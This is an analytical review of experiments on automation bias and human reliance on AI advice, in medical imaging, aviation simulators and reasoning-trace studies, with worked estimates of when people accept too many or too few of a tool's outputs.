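If a tool improves enough, people who keep rejecting its output at the old rate will make worse decisions than the tool would alone. Schoeffer and colleagues show this with a limiting case in which a user rejects every incorrect output, so any further rejections are of correct ones. Her accuracy is then the share of outputs she accepts plus the tool's error rate. If the tool's accuracy is r, she is more accurate than the tool only when the share she accepts exceeds 2r − 1.

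To have any chance of being more accurate than a tool that is right 70% of the time, a doctor using it has to accept more than 40% of its output. The threshold rises to 80% for a tool that is right 90% of the time, and to 96% for one that is right 98% of the time. If she rejects one in ten of the 98% tool's outputs, she can be right at most 92% of the time, however skilled she is.

People often don't do what this argument requires. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. People switched only 34% of the time when the AI correctly contradicted their first answer, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it wrongly contradicted a correct one.

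These figures let us estimate what would happen if people always switched to the AI's answer. The AI correctly contradicted people in 21% of cases and wrongly contradicted them in 13%. Over 1,000 cases, always switching would add about 139 right answers and lose about 104, raising accuracy by about 3.5 points. The harm would outweigh this gain if a newly accepted error did more than 1.3 times as much harm as a missed correction.

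Berger and colleagues tested a method in which a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides when they disagree. It was 4.45 points more accurate on average than showing people the AI's advice. The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong. The method thus let more of the AI's errors through, but was still more accurate overall because the AI was usually right. The second person had to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

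In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) conclude from earlier automation studies that people depend more on an aid as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. In one of those studies, people steering simulated ships followed an aid only 71% of the time, although it was 87% reliable. Ships passed each other at more than twice the distance when people followed the aid, but people chose when to follow it, so the cases may have differed in difficulty. The question-answering teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* also missed the AI's help (3.9% of opportunities) more often than it misled them.

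*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) objects that users who accept everything an accurate system tells them perform better but aren't relying on it appropriately, because they are merely complying. The distinction may not matter to their patients or customers, but it should matter to an employer, because an employee who accepts everything is no safeguard against the system's errors. The employer could save her time or give her something she can usefully check.

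### Are rarer errors harder to catch?

The main reply to this argument is that people get worse at catching errors as errors become rarer. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) had 193 people choose uncrewed vehicles for 120 simulated missions, with an aid that was either 65% or 90% reliable. People with the better aid decided faster and more accurately, but they were also more likely to accept its mistakes. Showing how the aid had calculated its scores stopped people from needlessly rejecting the weaker aid's advice, but it did not stop them from accepting the better aid's mistakes.

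This effect would have to be very large to cancel the benefit of a much better tool. If a tool's error rate falls from 35% to 10%, people would have to accept 3.5 times as large a share of its wrong outputs to be misled as often as before. That is impossible if they already accepted more than 29% of them, because the new share would exceed 100%. The danger is greater when a slightly improved tool gains a much better reputation.

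Checking less can also be sensible. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models a worker who checks AI drafts until further checking would take more time than it saves. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and dealing with one that slips through takes 600. A worker who knows the AI's true error rate will let an error through in about 0.85% of drafts, whether the AI errs in 10% of them or 2%, because the share of wrong drafts she accepts rises from 8.5% to about 42% as the AI improves. The better AI saves her time without making the finished work more accurate. She stops checking only when the AI errs in fewer than 0.85% of drafts, and from then on the work improves with the AI.

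In Lijo's model, therefore, a rise in accepted errors may be a sign of carelessness, but a rise in wrong acceptance is not. Suppose the AI errs in 10% of drafts and the worker believes it errs in 1%. She lets through ten times as many errors as she should. She appears to save about 12 minutes per draft, but actually loses 33.5 minutes once someone has dealt with the errors. If she instead believed the AI to be ten times worse than it is, she would lose only about seven minutes.

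Lijo tested the prediction on AI reviewers, not people. Reviewers who were told that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of the true rate checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. They let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they were told the true rate.

Better models may also make errors that take longer to find. If the search in Lijo's example took ten minutes instead of five, even a fully informed worker would let through twice as many errors. *EduPanel* (2026) provides some evidence that subtle errors are harder to catch. Researchers planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos, and experts caught 55% of the ratings that were four points off, 41% of those three points off and 29% of those two points off. But slightly wrong ratings probably do less harm than badly wrong ones, so errors that are harder to catch may also matter less.

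User trust and trustworthiness don't always go together. *AI Mismatches* (2025) gives the example of legal motions drafted with ChatGPT, where a fake citation is hard to spot and even harder to correct. It also notes that users are more careful when they expect many mistakes, which implies that a good record makes them less careful.

Adding reviewers may not solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the prevalence effect, in which the rarity of something distorts people's judgement of whether it is present. Reviewers who see the same low rate can develop the same bias, so their errors may not cancel out. The paper is about people who label rare events in data, but people who review a good model's outputs are also looking for something rare.

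Suppose a tool's reliability improves from 75% to 95% while the share of its errors that users accept rises from 56% to 90%. Accepted errors would still fall from about 140 to 45 per 1,000 uses, so total harm would rise only if the average accepted error became more than three times as harmful. That is unlikely if people keep using the tool for the same work, but it could easily happen if a hospital that had used the tool to sort routine scans began using it to decide who needs emergency surgery.

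## How readily do people accept wrong output from a machine?

People in experiments often accept between a third and two-thirds of a machine's mistakes. They would have made some of these mistakes without the machine, so the share it causes is smaller. To measure that share, researchers also need to know how often people get the same cases wrong on their own.

### Errors of omission and commission

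The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied automation bias in the 1990s, as computers took over more of the work in airline cockpits. They distinguished omission errors, in which people fail to notice a problem that the machine did not report, from commission errors, in which people follow a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it or despite evidence against it.

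*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were.

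Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, although the screen showed the correct information.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those who didn't. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and lost about six on the other 12. An aid that failed on more than about 20% of events would have reduced the total number of correct responses if students had responded to it in the same way.

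### Why people follow a machine that is wrong

Busy people may stop scanning for problems when they think a machine is doing it for them. This seems more likely than the other two explanations, saved effort and divided attention. People do have a reason to skip the effort of checking when an aid is usually right. But the students with the aid said they worked as hard as the others, and they followed the target no better, so there is no sign that they used the saved effort elsewhere. Divided attention can't be the whole explanation either, because the students without the aid had the same crowded screen and missed almost nothing.

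Eye movements support this explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI marks on the images. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. They also looked less often and for less time in these cases, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

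A machine's good record may encourage deference, but people can follow its mistakes without overestimating its accuracy. Students in Skitka's study guessed that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, but 94% were. By Lee and See's standard of calibration, they trusted the aid too little, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. Students who thought it erred more often tended to follow fewer wrong instructions (a correlation of −0.44).

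People may also feel that the machine shares responsibility for the result. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to follow more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). But they answered this question after the task, so they may have been describing what they had done rather than why they did it. In a second experiment, Skitka had 48 students work alone and 96 work in pairs. The pairs did not make detectably fewer errors of either kind, though two people should have been more likely than one to notice a problem. The second student also had arithmetic to do, which may have distracted them.

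Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional pilots in simulated flights. Their attempt to make some pilots feel more accountable had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also remembered seeing confirming signs that had not been there. An assurance program that asks users whether they checked an output may therefore get a sincere but false answer.

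### The mammography benchmark

Dratsch and colleagues extended this research to medical AI in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. They made the first ten correct, to give the supposed product a good record, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

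| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 points |

The fall from 79.7% to 19.8%, which people often cite as the harm from wrong advice, also includes any benefit from correct advice, because it compares the two with each other rather than with no advice. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, for example, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 points and correct ones raised it by about 20.

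In a smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called these scans normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

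Experience does not always protect people this well. A 2025 review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found 11 studies that compared how experts and novices acted on AI advice. In four, experts followed the advice less often than novices, and the other seven found no clear relationship. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training.

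### Gains from right advice and losses from wrong advice

More recent studies measure both effects in the same people. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones to look for abnormalities on X-rays of arms and hands. Participants gave an answer, then saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, followed by its diagnosis, and could change their answer. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, but only the rise was statistically significant.

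In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an AI assistant listened and listed possible diagnoses. The researchers hid the list in 120 randomly assigned consultations so they could count how often doctors agreed with the assistant without having seen its list.

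The table shows how often people's answers matched the AI's. For the radiographers, it compares their answers before and after they saw the AI's output. For the doctors, it compares consultations where the list was hidden with those where it was visible.

| Group | AI right, unseen | AI right, seen | AI wrong, unseen | AI wrong, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student radiographers | 44% | 57% | 41% | 51% |
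| Qualified radiographers | 51% | 65% | 31% | 36% |
| Family doctors | 64% | 82% | 40% | 57% |

The doctors' first diagnosis matched the AI's wrong suggestion 57% of the time when they could see the suggestion and 40% of the time when they couldn't. Because they often reached the same wrong answer without the AI, the 57% figure alone would overstate how much they relied on it. The estimated effect of seeing the suggestion was the difference of about 17 points, which was not statistically significant (the plausible range ran from −3 to +37).

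Seeing the list raised the doctors' agreement with the AI by almost the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong, so it did not make them better at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones. They benefited because the AI was right more often than not. After statistical adjustment, they included the correct diagnosis among their answers (up to three per patient) in 75% of consultations with the list and 62% without it. The qualified radiographers were more selective. Their agreement rose by about 15 points when the AI was right and by only 4 when it was wrong.

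The AI seemed to help the doctors most with difficult cases. It raised their accuracy by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 points on the easiest quarter. But Cusacovich and colleagues judged difficulty by how the unaided doctors in the same experiment had done, so cases on which those doctors happened to do badly would count as hard, which exaggerates the contrast. The paper's listed affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

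Correct advice from software doesn't always improve people's decisions. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave 21 clinicians and trainees four children's records each and asked whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the four children, software highlighted possible signs of autism and suggested a diagnosis. Participants were right 66.7% of the time without the software, 62.5% when its suggested diagnosis was correct, and 40% when it was wrong. They were about as confident when the suggestion was wrong as when it was correct.

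When the software was wrong, trainees were wrong in all four of their decisions, while fully trained clinicians were right in four of six. These samples are too small to show how much training or experience matters.

One of the records contained, by mistake, a sentence stating that the child had autism. The software suggested otherwise, and four of the six people who used it on this record decided wrongly. Three of the six people who read the record without the software also decided wrongly, which suggests that some people overlook plain evidence even when no machine contradicts it.

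### Would a human adviser do the same harm?

Skitka's experiment compared a machine's help with no help, so it doesn't establish her conclusion that automation bias is unique to automated settings. The students might have relied as heavily on a person calling out the events.

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues tested this more directly. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

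Both groups of physicians did much worse when the advice was wrong, and the label made no detectable difference to their accuracy. Among the radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both cases that came with wrong advice, as did 42% of the other physicians. Nobody worked without advice, so some of these errors may be due to the difficulty of the cases rather than the bad advice.

The radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but they were no better at resisting its mistakes. Everett and colleagues describe a similar gap between stated trust and behaviour among people who took moral advice from AI.

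If any confident adviser can mislead people, a hospital should compare an AI tool with the colleague it replaces, whose mistakes may be just as persuasive. The hospital still has reasons to worry more about the tool. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague, and can then discuss it. Software may give an answer before they have formed a view. A faulty tool can also give the same bad advice in hundreds of hospitals, while a colleague's mistake usually affects only a few patients.

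### Do the experiments predict behaviour at work?

In most of these experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than anyone would want from a real tool. It was wrong in 30% of the test cases for the mammography radiologists and 43% of the examinations for the radiographers. People who see many mistakes may become wary, as users of the less reliable aid did in the uncrewed-vehicle experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, and accept a smaller share of errors than they would at work. But they also know that no patient will suffer if they are careless, which may lead them to accept more.

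The mix of cases can be just as unrealistic. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used mammograms from women half of whom had cancer. In ordinary screening, radiologists find cancer in fewer than one woman in 100.

Sánchez says real clinical systems err far less often than the simulated AI in the mammography experiment, but his review includes an exception, the Epic Sepsis Model. Hundreds of US hospitals used it to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

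The best evidence from real work is more encouraging. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Between screening rounds, another 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The rate should have been higher in the AI group if radiologists had often missed cancers because the AI missed them.

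This is a net result, so the radiologists may have accepted many of the AI's mistakes while it helped them find other cancers. But the benefit did not depend on a second person checking every case. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* explains that Britain normally has two people read each mammogram, with a further step to settle disagreements. The Swedish trial gave about 90% of its AI-supported examinations to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That review also reports higher detection with AI in Danish and German screening.

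One study points to a different risk, that doctors who routinely use AI become worse at working without it. At four Polish centres, 19 doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before they began using it routinely, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. They may have become less watchful, although a change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop. The finding doesn't show how many of the AI's errors doctors accept.

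Less is known about work in which AI drafts something and a person signs it off. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 121 reported favourable results, mostly on short-term measures. Only 11 covered administrative tasks, such as checking AI-written notes or billing codes. Four of the 11 scored the output against a reference answer, which is needed to count the errors that reviewers let through.

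Programmers who review AI-written code and people who approve the actions of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) do similar work, but results from radiology may not apply to them. Sánchez suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that AI helps most when people can check its output with little effort. Programmers can often do this by running tests. Someone who approves dozens of harmless actions before a harmful one appears is more like Skitka's students.

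### When people reject good output

People also fail to use advice that would help them. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through written cases with ordinary reference sources, and half of them could also use the language model GPT-4. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for the others. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. The researchers suggested that physicians may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but did not test these explanations.

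In the other studies, people also missed chances to benefit from correct output. When the AI was right about an X-ray, the qualified radiographers still gave the wrong answer 35% of the time after seeing its diagnosis. This is partly understandable, since the AI was right on only 57% of the examinations. Their trust fell from 3.9 to 3.2 on a scale of 0 to 5 during the experiment, perhaps because they noticed its errors. Leroy and colleagues suspect that the fully trained clinicians in the autism study were too sceptical, because they were right only 56% of the time when the software was right, but this figure is based on 16 decisions.

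Whether people see advice before or after they answer may help explain why some studies find overreliance and others find underreliance. Gaube and colleagues showed physicians the advice along with the X-ray, and many accepted it even when it was wrong. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people answered first and usually kept their answer even when the AI correctly contradicted them. The tasks and the people also differed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of timing. If timing does matter, requiring doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's would probably reduce the number of errors they accept, but they would also reject more correct advice.

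## Do explanations help people reject wrong answers?

Many AI systems give reasons with their answers, partly in the hope that people who follow the reasoning will notice when it goes wrong. Another view is that people take an explanation as a sign of competence and accept the answer without examining the reasons. If explanations help people notice errors, people should accept wrong answers less often and correct answers at least as often as before, whereas if they take explanations as a sign of competence, they should accept both more often. As in the used-car experiment, we can't tell which view is right from overall accuracy, since it may rise only because people agree with the AI more often.

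Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes faithful explanations, which reflect how a model actually reached its answer, from plausible ones, which make sense to readers, and useful ones, which help readers achieve their goals. Language models are very good at sounding plausible. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, warn that models can present invented facts as fluently and confidently as true ones, so people may wrongly take fluency as a sign of reliability. But faithfulness alone doesn't determine whether an explanation is useful, since a user may be helped by spotting a mistake in an unfaithful explanation or be unable to follow a faithful one.

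### Early evidence that explanations persuade

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, an often-cited experiment from before the spread of chatbots, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) recruited around 100 online workers for each version of three tasks. In two tasks, workers judged whether reviews (of beer in one, books in the other) were positive or negative. In the third, they answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. The researchers picked cases on which the AI was about as accurate as unaided people had been in trial runs (84% against roughly 86% on the reviews, and 65% against 67% on the logic questions). Otherwise people could have improved simply by deferring to a more accurate AI.

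Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and how confident it was. Some people also saw reasons, which were highlighted phrases for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions. The reasons did not detectably improve accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews, people were right 88% of the time with highlighted phrases and 89% without them.

On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as the rival account predicts. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved people's accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people could judge these reviews correctly on their own. They suggest that people saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

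People liked the explanations anyway. When experts chose the reasons, 70% of people judging beer reviews found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% for book reviews, and 63% and 45% for logic questions. An assurance program that relied on a user survey would have concluded that the explanations worked.

### Explanations that make checking cheap

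Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that earlier experiments had tested explanations where they were least likely to help. For example, to check an AI's reasons for its answer to a question about a passage, a person has to read the passage, and by then she could have answered the question herself. If checking takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will do neither and accept the AI's answer.

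On this account, people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain. Suppose the AI is wrong one time in five, and a worker earns 50 cents for each right answer. If checking always led her to the right answer, it would gain her 10 cents on average. If solving the problem herself feels like 15 cents' worth of effort, she will accept the AI's answer. If an explanation cuts the effort to 3 cents' worth, she will check. But if a right answer earns her only 1 cent, checking gains her a fifth of a cent on average, and even a very clear explanation may not be worth reading.

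Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was usually right about 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. This route passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

The highlighted route made no detectable difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50 and very tedious to solve, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits. Written directions ("left, up, right") took so much effort to follow that they worked no better than no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a right answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. In a small exploratory test, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

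These results are good evidence that overreliance is partly a choice, and that people overrely less when checking is easier or more rewarding. They are weaker evidence about the explanations people see in practice. In the mazes, every wrong answer came with visible proof that it was wrong, but a chatbot may support a wrong answer with an argument in which every step looks sound.

### Explanations from language models

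Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested explanations of this kind in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They asked 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each question came with an answer from an AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, and varied whether each included a paragraph of explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

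| Response | Correct acceptance | Wrong acceptance | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11 points |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −5 points |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5 points |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3 points |

People who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than correct ones because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of people in a trial run had answered correctly. The wrong answers to these questions therefore tended to sound more likely.

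Explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers, which fits the rival account. But they raised acceptance of correct answers by 11 points and of wrong ones by less than 5, so people became slightly better at telling the two apart. Kim and colleagues did not report a statistically significant difference between the two increases, so this improvement may be due to chance.

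Other answers from the same people are less encouraging. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated the justification at 5.52 when the AI was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. When a wrong answer came without an explanation or sources, 65% said they would probably ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation. The explanation made people less inclined to ask a question that might have exposed the mistake.

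Sources did better than explanations, lowering acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raising acceptance of correct answers by 6. When a response had sources, adding an explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 9 points, which undid most of that reduction.

### Finding flaws in a reasoning trace

Many newer language models write intermediate steps, known as a reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. A trace gives users more to check than a paragraph of explanation, but they still have to notice the flaws in it.

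Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in such chains of reasoning. Each of 800 online workers saw one picture and a short description of a social situation, along with an AI's reasoning and verdict on whether the conduct was morally acceptable. They then said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

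| Reasoning chain | People who reported an error | Average trust (scale of 1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People noticed most contradictions and inventions but overlooked most missing steps. A missing step raised the share of people who reported an error by only 24 percentage points, from the 15.5% who reported errors in sound reasoning. This weakness is serious because missing steps were the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in the unaltered reasoning of six models. Confident wording, such as "clearly" or "without doubt", made people less likely to report an error but did not change their trust.

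Park and colleagues conclude that people's trust mainly reflects whether they agree with the verdict. Ratings of trust and agreement were strongly correlated (0.82). But people did respond to bad reasoning. Their average trust was about a point lower when the reasoning chain contradicted itself or included something made up. People answered the question about errors before rating their agreement, so some may have agreed less because they had just found a mistake. That would help explain why people who agreed more tended to report fewer errors. Being asked to look for errors probably also made them more careful than ordinary readers.

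The layout of the reasoning may also affect how easily people find its flaws. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people solutions to arithmetic, factual or logic problems in six formats, with errors planted in some of the solutions. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people located 95.5% of the errors and reported an error in 7.7% of the sound solutions. When the reasoning stated a plan and then carried it out, they located 57.1% of the errors and reported one in 19.2% of the sound solutions.

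Lim and colleagues stress that people still preferred the format with a plan. The evidence for this is thin, because 13 people chose it and 11 chose plain steps. The difference in performance is much larger, but it rests on at most 50 judgements of each format. Each person also saw the same problem in all six formats, so comparing the versions may have made an error easier to spot. Someone who reads a single solution at work could not make that comparison.

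### Do reasoning traces persuade without informing?

Participants in *Critical or Compliant?* judged whether the reasoning was flawed, whereas those in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) judged whether the answer itself was right. They were given eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for India's elite engineering colleges, each with an answer from DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow some of the science but were unlikely to solve the problems. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

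The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw one type of explanation, which was either the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer.

| What people saw | Correct acceptance | Wrong acceptance | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
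| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points |

The figures in Palod and colleagues' study don't support their conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided arguments helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones. People who saw the full trace accepted far more correct answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. They were as good at telling the two apart as people who saw arguments on both sides. The summary also did better than the bare answer on both measures. The result for summaries matters in practice because, as they note, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users what appear to be summaries instead of full traces.

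The researchers also report that traces increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But this share was highest for people who saw only the answer (47.3%) and lower for people who saw the full trace (41.9%). They attribute the 47.3% figure to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. However, they assigned people to the conditions at random, so limited knowledge should have affected every group about equally.

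The experiment is too small to show that traces do inform people. Each rate in the table comes from about 100 judgements. A rough calculation that treats these judgements as independent suggests that showing people the full trace instead of the bare answer could plausibly change their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by anywhere from −4 to 34 points. The paper reports no statistical tests of these differences.

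Traces may have helped people judge answers partly because some traces looked bad. When people said a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and were right in 56% of their judgements. When they said it had not helped, they accepted the answer only 36% of the time and were right in 67%. A confusing trace may therefore be a useful warning. If so, a company that tidied up its model's traces to please users could remove the warning without improving the answers.

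The full trace differed from the two-sided arguments mainly in making people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. If the same acceptance rates held for a model that was right 90% of the time, then over 1,000 answers, people who saw the trace would accept about 66 more correct answers and about 7 more wrong ones than people who saw both arguments. The two-sided arguments would then be the better choice only if accepting a wrong answer did more than about nine times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

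### What do reviews of many studies show?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 74 studies that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone. It tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Explanations from the AI made no clear difference to how well the combination did.

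This standard is hard to meet. If a doctor is right 70% of the time, an AI 90% of the time, and the two together 85%, the combination counts as a failure because it is less accurate than the AI alone, even though the doctor has improved by 15 points. The result matters a great deal to a hospital that could let the AI decide alone, but less to one that must keep a doctor in charge. It also doesn't show whether explanations help doctors catch the AI's errors.

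In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same 74 studies to see whether people did better when they learned the right answer after each case. They measured how far the joint performance of the human and the AI was above or below that of the better of the two alone, in standard deviations.

| Explanations given | Results pooled | Combination compared with the better party | Plausible range |
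|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

This pattern makes sense, because people who find out which answers were wrong can learn what a bad explanation looks like. But none of the 74 studies randomly assigned who received feedback, and only ten provided any. Those ten may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. The table also can't show that explanations do harm without feedback, since it leaves out people who received no explanations.

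In their experiment, Bansal and colleagues told people after each answer whether it was right. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks, even when they saw only the AI's confidence, and adding explanations made no detectable difference. The improvement may therefore come more from feedback than from explanations, although Berger, Burton and colleagues found no clear benefit from feedback in studies without explanations.

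Newer work has not overturned the earlier findings. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that in visual reasoning tasks, most of the gain in accuracy came from seeing the AI's answer. The researchers found no significant differences between the kinds of information they added to the answer.

Most of this research has focused on overreliance, which Vasconcelos and colleagues describe as the most frequent kind of error in experiments with AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2025 review by Hemmer and colleagues that found underreliance to be more common. Which error people make more often probably depends on the task and on how accurate the AI is. If underreliance is the bigger problem, the case for explanations is stronger, because they affect how people respond to correct answers more consistently than how they respond to wrong ones. In the experiment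 by Kim and colleagues, explanations cut the share of correct answers that people rejected from 33% to 22%. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people rejected 40% of correct answers when they saw the answer alone, and between 25% and 34% when they also saw an explanation, depending on its kind. A hospital whose doctors ignore a good tool might therefore benefit from adding explanations even if they didn't help the doctors catch errors.

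### When do reasons improve discrimination?

An explanation can expose an error only if checking it takes much less work than doing the task and a wrong answer leaves a flaw that the user can see. The highlighted maze routes met both requirements. Kim and colleagues' explanations were quick to read, but for nine of the twelve questions, the explanation of the wrong answer contained no contradiction that would reveal the error.

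Designers can reduce the work of checking. In *ReTrace*, Felder and Miller (2025) turned long reasoning traces into interactive diagrams and found that people understood the reasoning more accurately and with less perceived effort than when they read the raw text. But a person can fully understand an argument without knowing that one of its facts is false.

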